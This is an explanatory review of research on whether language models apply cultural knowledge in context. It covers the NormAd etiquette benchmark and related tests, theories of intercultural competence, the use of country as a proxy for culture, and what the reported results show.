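# Cultural adaptability in language models: applying cultural knowledge in context

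## What cultural adaptability means and how it is tested

Cultural adaptability is the ability of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to adjust its judgements and answers to the cultural context of the user or the situation. Companies offer the same few models to people in nearly every country, and advice about a gift or a dinner invitation that suits a user in Texas may embarrass one in Japan. Researchers first tested what models know about such differences. According to *The Culture Within* (2026), researchers have more recently examined whether models adapt their judgements and responses to the context.

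*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) gives "Is it okay to eat with your left hand in India?" as a typical question from older tests. The question names both the country and the custom, so a model only needs to have learned that people in India generally consider this disrespectful. The paper's own test, NormAd, uses short stories instead. In one of them, Sarah eats with her left hand, and the model must judge whether what she did was socially acceptable. The story doesn't say where she is. If the model is told that the meal takes place in India, it should answer no, but the same story set in a country without the custom calls for a different answer. The model has to recall a norm that the story doesn't mention, recognize that it applies to Sarah's action, and base its answer on it.

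Cultural knowledge means the facts a model can state about the practices, norms and values of a group. Adaptability means applying that knowledge in context, as a model would need to do in Sarah's story. Rao and colleagues draw on theories of intercultural competence and want models to work from values that the user provides or that the model can infer. A cultural cue is anything in the prompt that signals a culture, such as a country name, a stated norm, the language of the prompt or even the name of a shop. A persona is a described person, with traits such as country, age and education, whom the model has to answer as or help.

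### A typical knowledge test

To build *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to write down customs from their own lives, such as the Singaporean habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned each custom into a question with four options, and the writers then revised the question to make it harder for a model. Five people from the relevant region checked each question. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions.

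The test has two formats, and models score much lower on the harder one. In the easy format, the model picks one of four options. In the hard format, it judges each option separately as true or false, and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, fell from 89.6% to 61.4%, compared with 92.4% for people. The drop is partly because the options in the easy format hint at the answer. Chiu and colleagues wrote a trivial program that ignored the question and chose the option closest in meaning to the country's name (chopsticks for China, for example). It scored 40.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Models also did much worse on questions with several right answers, such as those about eating utensils in China, where people use spoons as well as chopsticks.

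Newer models still miss many questions of this kind. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang et al., July 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions from native-language sources in 11 language groups. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored highest, with 68.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6. The questions were deliberately difficult, since the team flagged for review any that its trial models answered too easily, so the scores do not measure the share of ordinary cultural facts that models know. Chen and colleagues also do not take a high score as proof of cultural competence, because a model may have the facts "yet still apply them inappropriately".

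### What a test of adaptability has to settle

To write a knowledge question, a researcher needs a fact and an answer key. To test adaptability, the researcher also has to decide which cue to give the model, what kind of response to ask for, and what makes a response good.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses a test called CAPRI, which shows the model a conversation and a photograph, along with a user question such as "What is the temperature?" A French user should get 40 °C and an American 104 °F. The test varies how strongly the conversation indicates the user's country. In the weakest condition, there is no earlier conversation, or one without any cultural detail. The next conditions include one or two hints, such as a thermometer bought at Fnac.com or a phone number in the French format. In the strongest condition, the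 user says which country they are from. In a separate task, the model only had to name the user's country.

With a single hint, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two hints almost always. Their choice of unit improved much more slowly. The models could work out where the user came from and recall which units that country uses, but they often failed to combine the two. When the researchers told them to infer the user's background before answering, the stronger models closed the gap, but much of it remained for smaller ones. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation in which models had to pick up unstated norms over a series of encounters. Smaller models could recognise a norm and still not act on it.

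The possible explanations for a wrong answer depend on how strong the cue is. If a model reads that one should avoid eating with the left hand and still approves of Sarah's behaviour, ignorance of India cannot be the reason. If the prompt contains only the word "India", the model may not know the norm or may have failed to use it, and the wrong answer alone does not show which. If the prompt only hints at the country, another possibility is that the model never worked out which country it was.

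Tests also differ in the type of response they require. Some researchers ask the model for a verdict, as in Sarah's case. Others ask it to fill in a survey as a given persona would, or to write advice. Verdicts and survey answers are easy to count, but few people ask a chatbot whether a stranger's table manners are acceptable. Free-form advice is closer to real use but much harder to score.

The hardest decision in designing a test is what to count as a correct answer. Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because each country has standardised them, but they still had to leave the United Kingdom out of the questions on distance and room size, where Britons mix metric and imperial. Etiquette has no such standard, so researchers can either use a published collection of norms or compare the model with real people. Rao and colleagues took their norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian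 educational resource based on community interviews, and they concede that it captures only the dominant narrative in each country. Comparing the model with real people is difficult because people disagree. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants agreed least when they judged scenarios from their own country, and models that matched the majority's choice could still misjudge how divided people were. A test with a single correct verdict on Sarah would not show any such division among Indians.

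The remaining option is to have a person or another language model judge the answers. Chen and colleagues used Gemini-3.1-Pro to mark the answers in MSQA, although it was also one of the models being tested and got the highest score. They list this as a limitation. The judge in MSQA only had to check whether an answer contained a known fact. Advice can't be checked this way, and a judge with the same blind spots as the model it is marking will not notice them.

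### The World Values Survey and the map of countries

Researchers who compare models with real people often use the World Values Survey, an international programme that has asked people about religion, family, politics and work since 1981. The Center for Political Studies says in *World Values Survey (WVS)* that the survey covers over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population. The 2017–2022 round, combined with the survey's European sister study, includes interviews with more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

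The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the World Values Survey into a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values, which *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains as how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. Each country is a point on the map, and the points fall into clusters that reflect history as well as values. Rao and colleagues use eight clusters: English-speaking, Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe, Confucian, Latin America, African-Islamic, and West and South Asia.

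The clusters make it easy to report where a model does well or badly without listing 75 countries, but they are very coarse. The African-Islamic cluster, for example, includes both Zimbabwe and Iraq. The map also doesn't measure table manners, which can differ a lot between countries that are close together on it, so a model can't use a country's position to work out which norm applies to Sarah.

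### Why country stands in for culture

Anthropologists had counted 164 definitions of culture by 1952 (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016, *Does Country Equate with Culture?*). Nobody can sample "a culture" directly, so researchers use a proxy. In NLP (natural language processing, the field that studies software for human language), the usual proxy is language. In *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of the field, 72.8% of papers rely mainly on language and 22.2% on a country or region. But for a story like Sarah's, country is the obvious choice. Surveys sample by country, recruitment platforms let researchers filter people by nationality, and reference works list norms by country. There is also a more principled reason to use country. Schools, laws and media have long stopped at national borders, so one might expect values to do the same.

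Taras and colleagues point out that country can stand in for culture only if people within a country resemble each other and differ from people elsewhere. They pooled 558 studies that used the framework of Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on values such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Only 16–21% of the variation in values was between countries, and the rest was within them. Their data were averages for groups of respondents. For individual survey responses, they cite Hofstede's own finding that country explained even less of the variance, 4.2%.

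In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues defend using nations as units of cultural analysis. They argue that culture is collective by definition, and that averaging over many people removes individual noise and leaves a country's central tendency. According to a World Values Survey summary of their paper, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explain hardly any variance beyond what nations explain.

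These positions conflict less than they seem to. A national average can be stable and distinct from the neighbours' averages but still predict individual citizens poorly. Averages are a reasonable place to start for a researcher testing whether a thousand simulated Egyptians answer a survey roughly as real Egyptians did. But a chatbot serves one Egyptian at a time, so variation within the country matters a great deal.

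Checking questions by country can discard regional knowledge. In CulturalBench, some questions about Welsh customs failed the agreement check because British annotators from outside Wales did not know the answers. Chiu and colleagues recovered the questions by sending them to people in Wales, but they could recruit regionally only in the United Kingdom and the United States, because the recruitment platform offered no categories finer than country for most other places. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 cultural tests in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* and faulted six for equating nation with culture, including one that gives Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand a single label. They recommend treating nationality as one layer of culture among several, alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties.

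### Language, rewriting and default values

Cultural adaptability is different from the ability to work in many languages. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, calls multilingual ability necessary but not sufficient for cultural competence. It is not always necessary, since a user in Delhi may well write in English, and every story in NormAd is in English. Language is also an ambiguous cue to a user's culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Models can also lose fluency without losing much cultural accuracy. Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, tested models on the culture of the Igbo, a people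 of Nigeria. Most models already did badly in English, and switching to Igbo mainly made the language worse, without making the cultural content significantly worse.

Cultural adaptability also differs from transcreation, which means rewriting a text for another culture, as when a translator replaces an unfamiliar dish in a children's book with a local one. In transcreation, the client names the target culture and asks for the change. With Sarah's story, nobody asks the model to rewrite the text for India, but the model has to judge the same story differently.

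Last, a model's default values, meaning the answers it gives when the prompt contains no cultural cue, don't measure how well it adapts. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), the uncued survey answers of both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were closer to the United States than to any of the five other countries in the comparison. When the prompt named Japan, DeepSeek's distance from Japan fell from about 252 to 98, while GPT-5's barely changed, from 255 to 253. GPT-5's distance from the United States rose from 87 to 318, but its answers ended up closer to India, France, China and Iran than to Japan. A researcher who checked only whether the cue changed GPT-5's answers would have wrongly concluded that the model had adapted to Japan.

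## Why tests of cultural knowledge may miss adaptability

Rao and colleagues built NormAd because they thought most cultural tests measure only whether a model knows facts, while competence also requires applying them. So a model can score well on such a test and still give a user bad advice, and a company that relies on the score will overestimate how ready the model is.

It's easy to check that most tests ask for facts, and the claim about competence is close to a definition. The conclusion needs more support. If models nearly always used the norms they knew, a knowledge test would predict their behaviour well, just as a written exam would be enough to license drivers if everyone who passed it could also drive. The argument therefore depends on how often models fail to use norms they know, which can't be determined from a theory of competence.

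### People who know the norm and still break it

The idea comes from research on people. *Cross-Cultural Code-Switching* (Molinsky, 2007) sets out a theory of what happens when someone has to follow foreign norms in a single encounter, such as a job interview. Molinsky borrowed the term "code-switching" from linguistics, where it means alternating between languages in conversation, and used it to mean deliberately changing one's behaviour to fit the norms of another culture. People learn scripts for common encounters from the culture they grow up in, and they must consciously override those scripts to switch.

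To switch successfully, a person has to know the foreign norm and notice that the situation calls for it, but even then they may fail. In one of Molinsky's examples, a Taiwanese manager has a Canadian boss who expects frank criticism in a performance review. The manager may know this and still feel that it is wrong to criticise a superior. Others are too nervous to perform the new behaviour well, especially in front of people who don't forgive mistakes. Molinsky quotes the psychologist Harry Triandis, who warned that anxious trainees may return to their old responses "with a new tenacity".

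The part of this theory about noticing applies to language models, although much of the theory is about emotions such as guilt and embarrassment, which the argument about models doesn't need. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for advice about sunscreen, where local expectations about clothing may also matter. A model could know those expectations but not connect them with the question.

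Models also have default cultural norms, which they must override when a situation calls for different ones. *The Culture Within* tested three models on everyday situations from 75 countries. When the prompt didn't name a country, their advice fitted the documented norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the difference to 7 to 9 points.

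Molinsky's paper offers propositions for others to test but reports no experiments. It is also about people changing their own behaviour, whereas in NormAd a model judges what somebody else did. The paper gives a reason to look for a gap between what models know about a culture and how they use that knowledge, but it can't show that there is one.

### From theories about people to levels for AI

Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, draw on three theories that educators and employers use to assess people.

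In 1986, Milton Bennett described intercultural sensitivity as a series of stages. People begin in denial, where they don't recognise cultural differences. In defence, they find the differences threatening and consider their own culture superior. Then they minimise the differences and assume that everyone is fundamentally alike. Later they accept the differences, adapt their behaviour to them, and finally integrate several cultural perspectives into their own identity.

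Christopher Earley and Soon Ang proposed the theory of cultural intelligence in 2003, in response to costly failures in overseas postings. Nejadgholi and colleagues use a version with four parts: motivation, knowledge, behaviour and metacognition. Metacognition here means planning, monitoring and adjusting one's own thinking during an encounter.

In Darla Deardorff's 2006 process model, attitudes such as curiosity, together with knowledge and skills such as listening, make a person more flexible and empathetic, which leads to more effective and appropriate behaviour. Experience and reflection then feed back into the process.

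Knowledge is one of four parts in Earley and Ang's theory and one of five in Deardorff's, and Bennett's stages hardly involve it. If these theories are even roughly right, a quiz about customs measures a small part of what makes people competent across cultures.

The theories rely heavily on motives and feelings, so it would be a mistake to apply them to a chatbot unchanged. Nejadgholi and colleagues discard motivation, attitudes and inner changes such as empathy, and keep what can be observed in text. They treat Bennett's stages as ways of writing. A model can express denial by writing that people everywhere are basically the same, or defence by describing one culture's way as more advanced. They group the remaining elements into three levels. Cultural awareness is having accurate facts, cultural sensitivity is presenting them respectfully, and cultural competence is adapting as the conversation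 develops.

Their example is a user who says they are from Japan and need help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. A model with cultural awareness can use the fact that Japanese workplaces value formality. A culturally sensitive model doesn't present this as a rule for every Japanese workplace, because regions, generations and companies differ. Competence can only show up later in the conversation, for example if the user adds that the colleague is an old friend and that their office is very informal. A competent model would then rewrite its stiff apology, while a model that had only the facts might defend it.

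Nejadgholi and colleagues classify CulturalBench as a test of awareness. They argue that only multi-turn conversations can test competence, and they name SocialCC, which uses simulated social interactions, as one of the few tests that do. NormAd therefore doesn't test competence by their standard, because the model gives one verdict on one story. But judging Sarah's meal takes more than recalling a fact, and it doesn't involve respectful wording. Their levels don't include a separate one for using a known norm in a single answer, which is the ability Rao and colleagues care about. Nejadgholi and colleagues say, however, that the boundaries between their levels aren't rigid.

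They also concede that the human theories mostly concern outsiders, such as expatriates, while many users want help with relationships in their own society. The apology could be either kind of case, because the user is from Japan but doesn't say where they work. An apology that suits an office in Osaka may be too formal for one in Toronto, so the best first response might be to ask where they work.

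### Cultures that no test includes

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, criticize existing tests for a different reason. A good score shows only that a model can handle the cultures it was tested on. Any combination of region, religion, age, profession or interest can define a culture (they mention dog lovers from Albuquerque), and all of these groups change over time, so no test can cover them all. NormAd, which covers 75 countries, has this problem as much as a quiz does.

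They explain what is missing with a thought experiment adapted from one by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two pairs of friends are shipwrecked and split between two islands, so that each person can reach their friend only by telegraph. Each pair has its own shared past and style of conversation. An octopus taps the cable and learns both styles purely as statistical patterns. It then cuts the cable and impersonates the people on the second island. The impersonation works until another pair is shipwrecked, and the newcomer on the first island asks to speak to their friend on the second.

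The octopus could reply that the friend isn't there, which amounts to refusing service to an unfamiliar group. It could answer in a style learned from the others and soon stop making sense, which is how Saha and colleagues think models treat underrepresented cultures now. Or it could alternate between fixed periods of listening and talking, which they compare to the current practice of training models on curated cultural data. That strategy fails whenever newcomers arrive at the wrong time. The best strategy is to detect that the pattern is new, keep the conversation going, and learn the new style from as few messages as possible. They call the corresponding ability in AI systems meta-cultural competence.

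To adapt, a system needs variational awareness, meaning some grasp of how much a practice differs between cultures, even when it doesn't know the details. It also needs to be able to explain what it is assuming about the user and ask for the information it lacks.

Saha and colleagues propose a way to measure variational awareness, using the side of the road people drive on. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right. If nobody has named a country, a model should be uncertain, and if somebody names Kenya, most of the uncertainty should disappear. They measure uncertainty with entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. For a split of two-thirds to one-third, this comes to 0.92 bits, and for a single certain answer it is zero. The score for variational awareness is the average fall in entropy when the question names a country:

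Δ = average over countries of [H(no country named) − H(country named)]

Saha and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with 25 questions about China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Naming the country should have reduced the model's uncertainty, but for each country it did so on fewer than half of the questions. The share was lowest for Iran, at 24%, and highest for India and the United States, at 48%. Factual accuracy, however, was lowest for the United States, at 36%, and highest for Kenya, at 48%. They conclude that accuracy and variational awareness are not strongly correlated.

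Five countries and one small model are very little evidence for that, and the researchers present the experiment only as an illustration. The measure also gives a model that is certain Kenyans drive on the right the same credit as one that is certain they drive on the left, which is correct. Variational awareness therefore can't replace a test of knowledge. The experiment also doesn't test the other half of the proposal, whether a system asks good questions when it is unsure.

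### What twenty tests treat as culture

AlKhamissi and colleagues sort 20 tests by how they treat culture. Some treat it as knowledge, meaning facts and traditions that a model can recall. Others treat it as preference, meaning shared attitudes, which researchers usually take from surveys or pooled ratings. Tests of performance examine how people express culture in particular situations, for example through stories or emotions. Tests of bias look for stereotypes in a model's output. Most of the prominent tests focus on knowledge and preference.

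This supports the claim that existing tests are narrow, but it doesn't put NormAd on the right side of the line. AlKhamissi and colleagues class it as a test of preference, because it compares a model's verdicts with pooled social judgements. They look for six recurring faults:

- relying on online sources that overrepresent Western, urban users
- equating countries with cultures
- letting a few annotators speak for a whole group
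- reducing moral judgement to survey scales or yes-or-no answers
- assuming that members of a culture agree
- removing the historical and social context of a situation

They find four of these problems in NormAd, all except equating countries with cultures and removing context. The criticism about online sources is puzzling, since NormAd's norms come from the interviews behind the Cultural Atlas. But the criticisms about simplified answers and assumed agreement are fair, since each story has a single correct label.

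AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the tests for their review by hand and don't claim that the selection is representative. They also didn't run any models, so their review can show that a test is narrow but not that models with high scores behave badly.

Bagheri Nezhad cites Kabir and colleagues, who found that open-ended and multiple-choice tests can lead to different conclusions about the same models. In an open answer, a model can express partial knowledge or offer a plausible alternative that isn't among the options. So a multiple-choice test can also underestimate a model, which is the opposite of the error that Rao and colleagues worry about.

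### Missing facts and unused facts

The most serious objection to the argument is that applying a norm requires knowing it. If a model misjudges Sarah's meal because it lacks that knowledge, a good knowledge test would have revealed the problem.

Recent models still lack many such facts. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a survey in which people from 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios. The models had to estimate each society's average rating. On average, they underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. For many scenarios, they were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, though they did better on kissing and flirting.

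To find out whether a model doesn't know a norm or knows it but doesn't apply it, researchers have to test the same model on that norm twice, once with a direct question and once in a situation where the norm matters. The results support Rao and colleagues' claim only if the model answers the direct question correctly but fails in the situation.

*CultureForest* (2026) comes close to this design. Each of its 5,378 questions describes a situation governed by three norms from the Cultural Atlas. A model counts as knowing a norm if it calls the norm true and its negation false. Models did better on questions where they knew most of the norms, but they still got many of these wrong. GPT-5.2 knew the fewest norms of the leading models but was the most accurate. In the smallest models, with up to 2 billion parameters, knowing the norms made almost no difference to accuracy.

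Some of these errors may still come from a missing fact, because knowing "most of the norms" can mean knowing two out of three. The researchers addressed this by putting all three norms in the prompt. Every model improved, but the gains were limited, and the researchers concluded that larger models mainly had trouble using the norms.

*CultureForest* also reports that the leading models scored between 92% and 96% when choosing among four options, but between 25% and 53% in a true-or-false format like the hard one in CulturalBench. Part of that drop comes from having to judge all four options correctly. A model that gets each judgement right 85% of the time, independently of the others, will get all four right only 52% of the time.

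In the open-ended version, models wrote their own answers, and a small trained model checked each one against the norms. The answers rarely violated a norm. They were much more often neutral, meaning they neither followed nor broke it. GPT-5.2's answers were neutral on about a third of the strictest norms. The researchers count a neutral answer as half as bad as a violation, which is reasonable if the user needed to hear about the norm but harsh if the advice was fine without it. The ranking of models stayed much the same when they tried other penalties, although this can't show how bad a neutral answer is.

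*The Culture Within* suggests that many failures occur because models don't know or don't recall a cultural norm, rather than because they can't apply it. When the prompt gave only the country, the three models' advice fitted the local norm 58% to 75% of the time. When the prompt also stated the norm, this rose to between 93% and 96%. In NormAd, however, even the best models scored below 82% when the prompt stated the norm.

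*The Culture Within* also found that models often went along with a false norm stated in the prompt, such as that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately, even when they had answered correctly given only the country. The researchers then blocked the model's internal access to the words of the false norm while it wrote its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of good answers from 18% to 58%, almost exactly the share when no norm was stated. The model therefore still had the knowledge but was overriding it. This is strong evidence that a model can answer wrongly even when it knows the relevant fact, but Sarah's story contains no false claim for a model to defer to.

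When a model can correct an error without being given any facts, the error is more likely to be a failure to use what it knows. In CAPRI, Miao and colleagues recovered right answers by telling models to infer the user's background first. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that picked the right meaning of a culture-specific expression from a list and then mistranslated it. Several models translated better when the researchers had them write notes on such expressions first. The notes came from the models themselves, so at least some of the earlier errors were failures to use what they knew.

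### When a knowledge test is enough

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Nejadgholi and colleagues accept that a system that only answers narrow factual questions needs, at a minimum, broad factual knowledge, and that tests of cultural facts measure this directly. If a user asks which side of the road Kenyans drive on, the system needs to give the correct answer and has little to adapt. A high score still doesn't show that the system will describe other cultures respectfully.

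They contrast this with a chatbot for schools. A pupil asks why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment, and the chatbot answers accurately. The pupil then explains that their own community relies on herbal remedies and rituals, and that some people there feel dismissed by modern medicine. The chatbot now has to stay accurate about medicine while talking to a member of the community it has just described. A test that ended with the first answer would not measure how well it does that.

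## Judging social situations with more or less context: the NormAd test

Rao and colleagues designed NormAd to test how well a model can judge behaviour by the norms of a particular place. The story and the question stay the same while the amount of cultural information in the prompt changes. NormAd is the general method, and NormAd-ETI is the set of etiquette stories they created to try it out.

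### From etiquette pages to 2,633 stories

The norms come from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas. For each country, it covers topics such as dining, visiting and gifts, with roughly five to ten norms on each. Some topics, such as pub etiquette or taarof (the Iranian code of politeness), appear for only a few countries. Rao and colleagues sorted all the topics into four categories: basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gift-giving.

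They then gave GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, the norms for one country and topic and had it write nine short stories. In three, a character follows a norm (labeled Yes), in three a character breaks one (No), and three are Neutral. For each story, GPT-4-turbo also wrote a rule of thumb (the specific norm needed to judge the story) and a value (a more abstract principle behind the rule). They instructed it not to mention any nationality, place or custom in the story. The worked examples in the prompt were about invented countries, such as Kalevonia, where guests take off their shoes.

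In a Neutral story, the character neither follows nor breaks the rule. Rao and colleagues created these stories using norms from a different cluster of the Inglehart–Welzel map, so that the rule would be unrelated to what the character does. In an example for Mexico, the rule is that one may compliment the food regardless of one's own taste, and in the story, Alex offers some lunch to a friend who turns up unexpectedly.

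GPT-4 checked whether each story was relevant to its rule, and the team regenerated the inconsistent ones over three rounds. This produced 2,726 stories, of which the team discarded 73 because the rule didn't fit the norms in the Atlas and 20 because the value wasn't a more abstract version of the rule. The remaining 2,633 stories cover 75 countries; 943 are Yes, 875 No and 815 Neutral. About half come from two of the map's eight clusters, African-Islamic and West and South Asia, so these weigh heavily in any overall score. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) used Rao and colleagues' later, corrected version, which has 2,615 stories.

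The human checks matter a lot because models from one family both wrote and filtered the stories. Two graduate students looked at 144 stories and agreed closely with GPT-4's filtering. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked 300 stories, three per story. By majority vote, they accepted 86% of the rules as faithful to the Atlas and 87% of the labels as correct, but only 76% of the values as relevant to the norms in the Atlas.

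These workers came from the United States, Mexico and India, and according to the consent form, they needed no prior knowledge of the countries in the stories. Because they were comparing texts, their approval shows that a story about Egypt is consistent with the Atlas's norms for Egypt, but not that Egyptians would agree with those norms. For evidence that they would, NormAd-ETI depends on the Atlas's own interviews and reviewers.

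### One story at three levels of context

In the Egyptian example, Michael is at a dinner party at his friend Tom's house. He eagerly finishes his food and makes sure the plate is completely empty to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to decide whether this was acceptable given the context in the prompt. It can answer Yes, No or Neither (the right answer for Neutral stories), and the right answer here is No.

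With the *rule of thumb*, the prompt states that it is correct to leave a small amount of food on the plate, to signify abundance and show appreciation, but it doesn't mention Egypt. The model only has to detect that an empty plate conflicts with the rule, which it could do equally well for an invented country such as Kalevonia. Rao and colleagues liken this to entailment, a standard NLP task in which a model decides whether one text follows from another.

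With *value plus country*, the prompt names Egypt and gives the value, which is respect and appreciation for the host's effort in preparing the meal, but the model has to supply the rule. Rao and colleagues describe this as an easier version of giving the country alone, because the value narrows down which norm is relevant. But the value could also mislead in Michael's case. He emptied his plate to show appreciation, so a model that knew nothing about Egyptian dinners might well conclude that he had done the right thing.

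With the *country alone*, the only cultural context in the prompt is the word "Egypt". The model has to work out which detail of the evening matters, recall what Egyptian hosts expect, and apply it. If it assumes that an empty plate compliments the cook, it will answer Yes.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, made this kind of mistake on a nearly identical story, in which a guest called Chris eats everything on the plate to show appreciation. The model approved when the prompt gave only a value about respecting the host's traditions, but correctly answered No when the prompt gave the rule about leaving a little food.

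### The original results

Rao and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for some of the tested models.

| | Rule of thumb | Value plus country | Country alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.6% | 62% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8% | 59% | 56% |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.3% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-2-13B | 71% | 34% | 53% |
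| GPT-3.5-turbo | 69% | 63% | 55% |
| People | 95.6% | 91.6% | not tested |

The paper's abstract reports that the best models scored below 82% with the rule in the prompt. That is true of Mistral-7B but leaves out GPT-4, which scored 87.6%. GPT-4 helped write the data, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it an unfair advantage, so there is good reason to treat it separately. But a reader who sees only the abstract will think the gap between people and the best model was almost twice as large as it was. The abstract also reports that models scored below 60% when given values and country information, although GPT-3.5-turbo reached 63% with both.

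Any advantage GPT-4 had with the rule disappeared when it was given only the country, and it did worse than Mistral-7B, a small open model. Newer models also do worse without the rule. In the audit by Singh and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93% with the rule and 65% with the country alone.

The 51% figure overstates how much GPT-4 gained from being told the country. Rao and colleagues also ran the stories with no cultural context. Averaged over the three labels, GPT-4 got 44% right with no context and 49% with the country, while Mistral-7B went from 48% to 54%. The models could therefore get most of their score without being told where the story took place, presumably because many of these actions are fine, or rude, almost anywhere. The five or six points that the country added are a better measure of how far a model adapts.

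### How well people did

At the rule-of-thumb level, two graduate students from India judged 480 stories, matched the label on 95.6% of them, and almost always agreed with each other. This is a solid baseline for a task that needs only careful reading, and it suggests the labels are more accurate than the Mechanical Turk workers' 87% would imply.

The baseline for value plus country is much weaker. Nine students took part, three each from India, China and South Korea, and each group judged 12 stories about its own country. The majority verdict matched the label on 33 of 36 stories (91.6%). With so few stories, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. The students also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.24 for the Indian group. The majority verdict hides this disagreement because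 it combines three judgments per story, while each model gave only one.

Even the bottom of that interval is well above the best model's 63%, so it seems safe to conclude that local students did better than these models. But the students judged only their own countries, while the models had to judge all 75. The figures therefore don't show that people in general are better at this than models, and Rao and colleagues don't expect people to be better. They point out that most people lack complete knowledge of other cultures, and even of their own, and they want models to do better than people when the prompt gives only the country. They didn't test people with only the country given, as Singh and colleagues also note.

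### Regions, gifts and the lean toward Yes

When given a value and a country as context, the stronger models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on stories from the African-Islamic cluster. Weaker models did badly on stories from all regions. Rao and colleagues suggest that larger and better-trained models make more use of Western cultural cues.

That could explain the gap when a model has to recall the norm. But there was a similar gap when the prompt stated the rule, so that the model didn't need to know anything about the country. Perhaps rules from English-speaking countries more often agree with a model's default norms, so it answers correctly even if it makes little use of the rule. A model that approves of empty plates by default would have to use the rule about leaving food on the plate to get the answer right. Accuracy by region isn't enough to tell whether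 this is the reason.

Models also did consistently worse on gift-giving than on the other three categories, again even with the rule in the prompt. Norms about gifts are often very detailed, specifying number, colour and presentation. In one story, Anna brings her friend 11 roses. The rule is to give an odd number of flowers but avoid 13, so Anna did nothing wrong, yet GPT-3.5-turbo answered No. The prompt contained all the cultural knowledge the model needed, so its mistake was in applying the rule.

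Accuracy also depended heavily on the correct label. Given only the country, the five best models averaged 75% on Yes stories but 43% on No stories. Rao and colleagues suspect an agreement bias or sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but the user in these prompts hasn't expressed an opinion for the model to agree with. Ignorance would produce the same pattern. Most of what guests do at dinner is acceptable, so a model that doesn't know the relevant taboo will reasonably guess Yes and get the No stories wrong. If ignorance is the main reason, the gap should shrink once the prompt states the rule, and it did shrink, from 32 points to 9.

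Ignorance of the rules can't explain the models' results on Neutral stories. Even with the rule in the prompt, the same five models averaged only 42% on these stories, compared with 98% for the students. Neutral stories account for about 70% of the five models' errors at this level. In the Mexican example, the rule is about complimenting food, so the expected answer is Neither, and a model that answers Yes because sharing one's lunch is kind gets no credit. Rao and colleagues attribute such answers to overconfidence, while Singh and colleagues attribute them partly to the wording of the question, which doesn't define "Neither".

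### Model size and preference training

Larger models generally did better when the prompt included the rule, but accuracy did not rise steadily with size. In the Llama-2 family, it rose from 48% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 71% for the 13-billion model, and the 70-billion model did no better than that. When the prompt gave only the country, the 70-billion model scored 31%, the lowest of the three. Answering "Neither" to every story would earn the same score, and the model's other statistics are also consistent with giving nearly the same answer each time. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what it knew about etiquette in the 75 countries.

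Rao and colleagues also looked at preference training, in which developers train a model further on people's judgements of which answers are better. They compared three methods on Llama-1 models that had already learned from example answers:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for preferred answers
- DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer
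- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which needs only single answers with a mark of good or bad

KTO worked best in the 30-billion-parameter model. With the rule in the prompt, it averaged 63% accuracy across the three labels, compared with 57% for DPO, 33% for PPO and 39% without preference training. No method exceeded 39% in the smaller models, and guessing would give 33%. Rao and colleagues conclude that KTO is the most effective option for cultural adaptability.

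The scores without context suggest a more modest conclusion: there is hardly any sign that KTO helped the model work out a country's norms for itself. When the prompt contained no cultural information, the 30-billion model got 33% right without preference training and 47% with KTO. Naming the country left the first score unchanged and added only two points to the second, so most of KTO's gain did not depend on the country's name. The KTO version did make better use of a stated rule, which raised its score from 47% to 63%.

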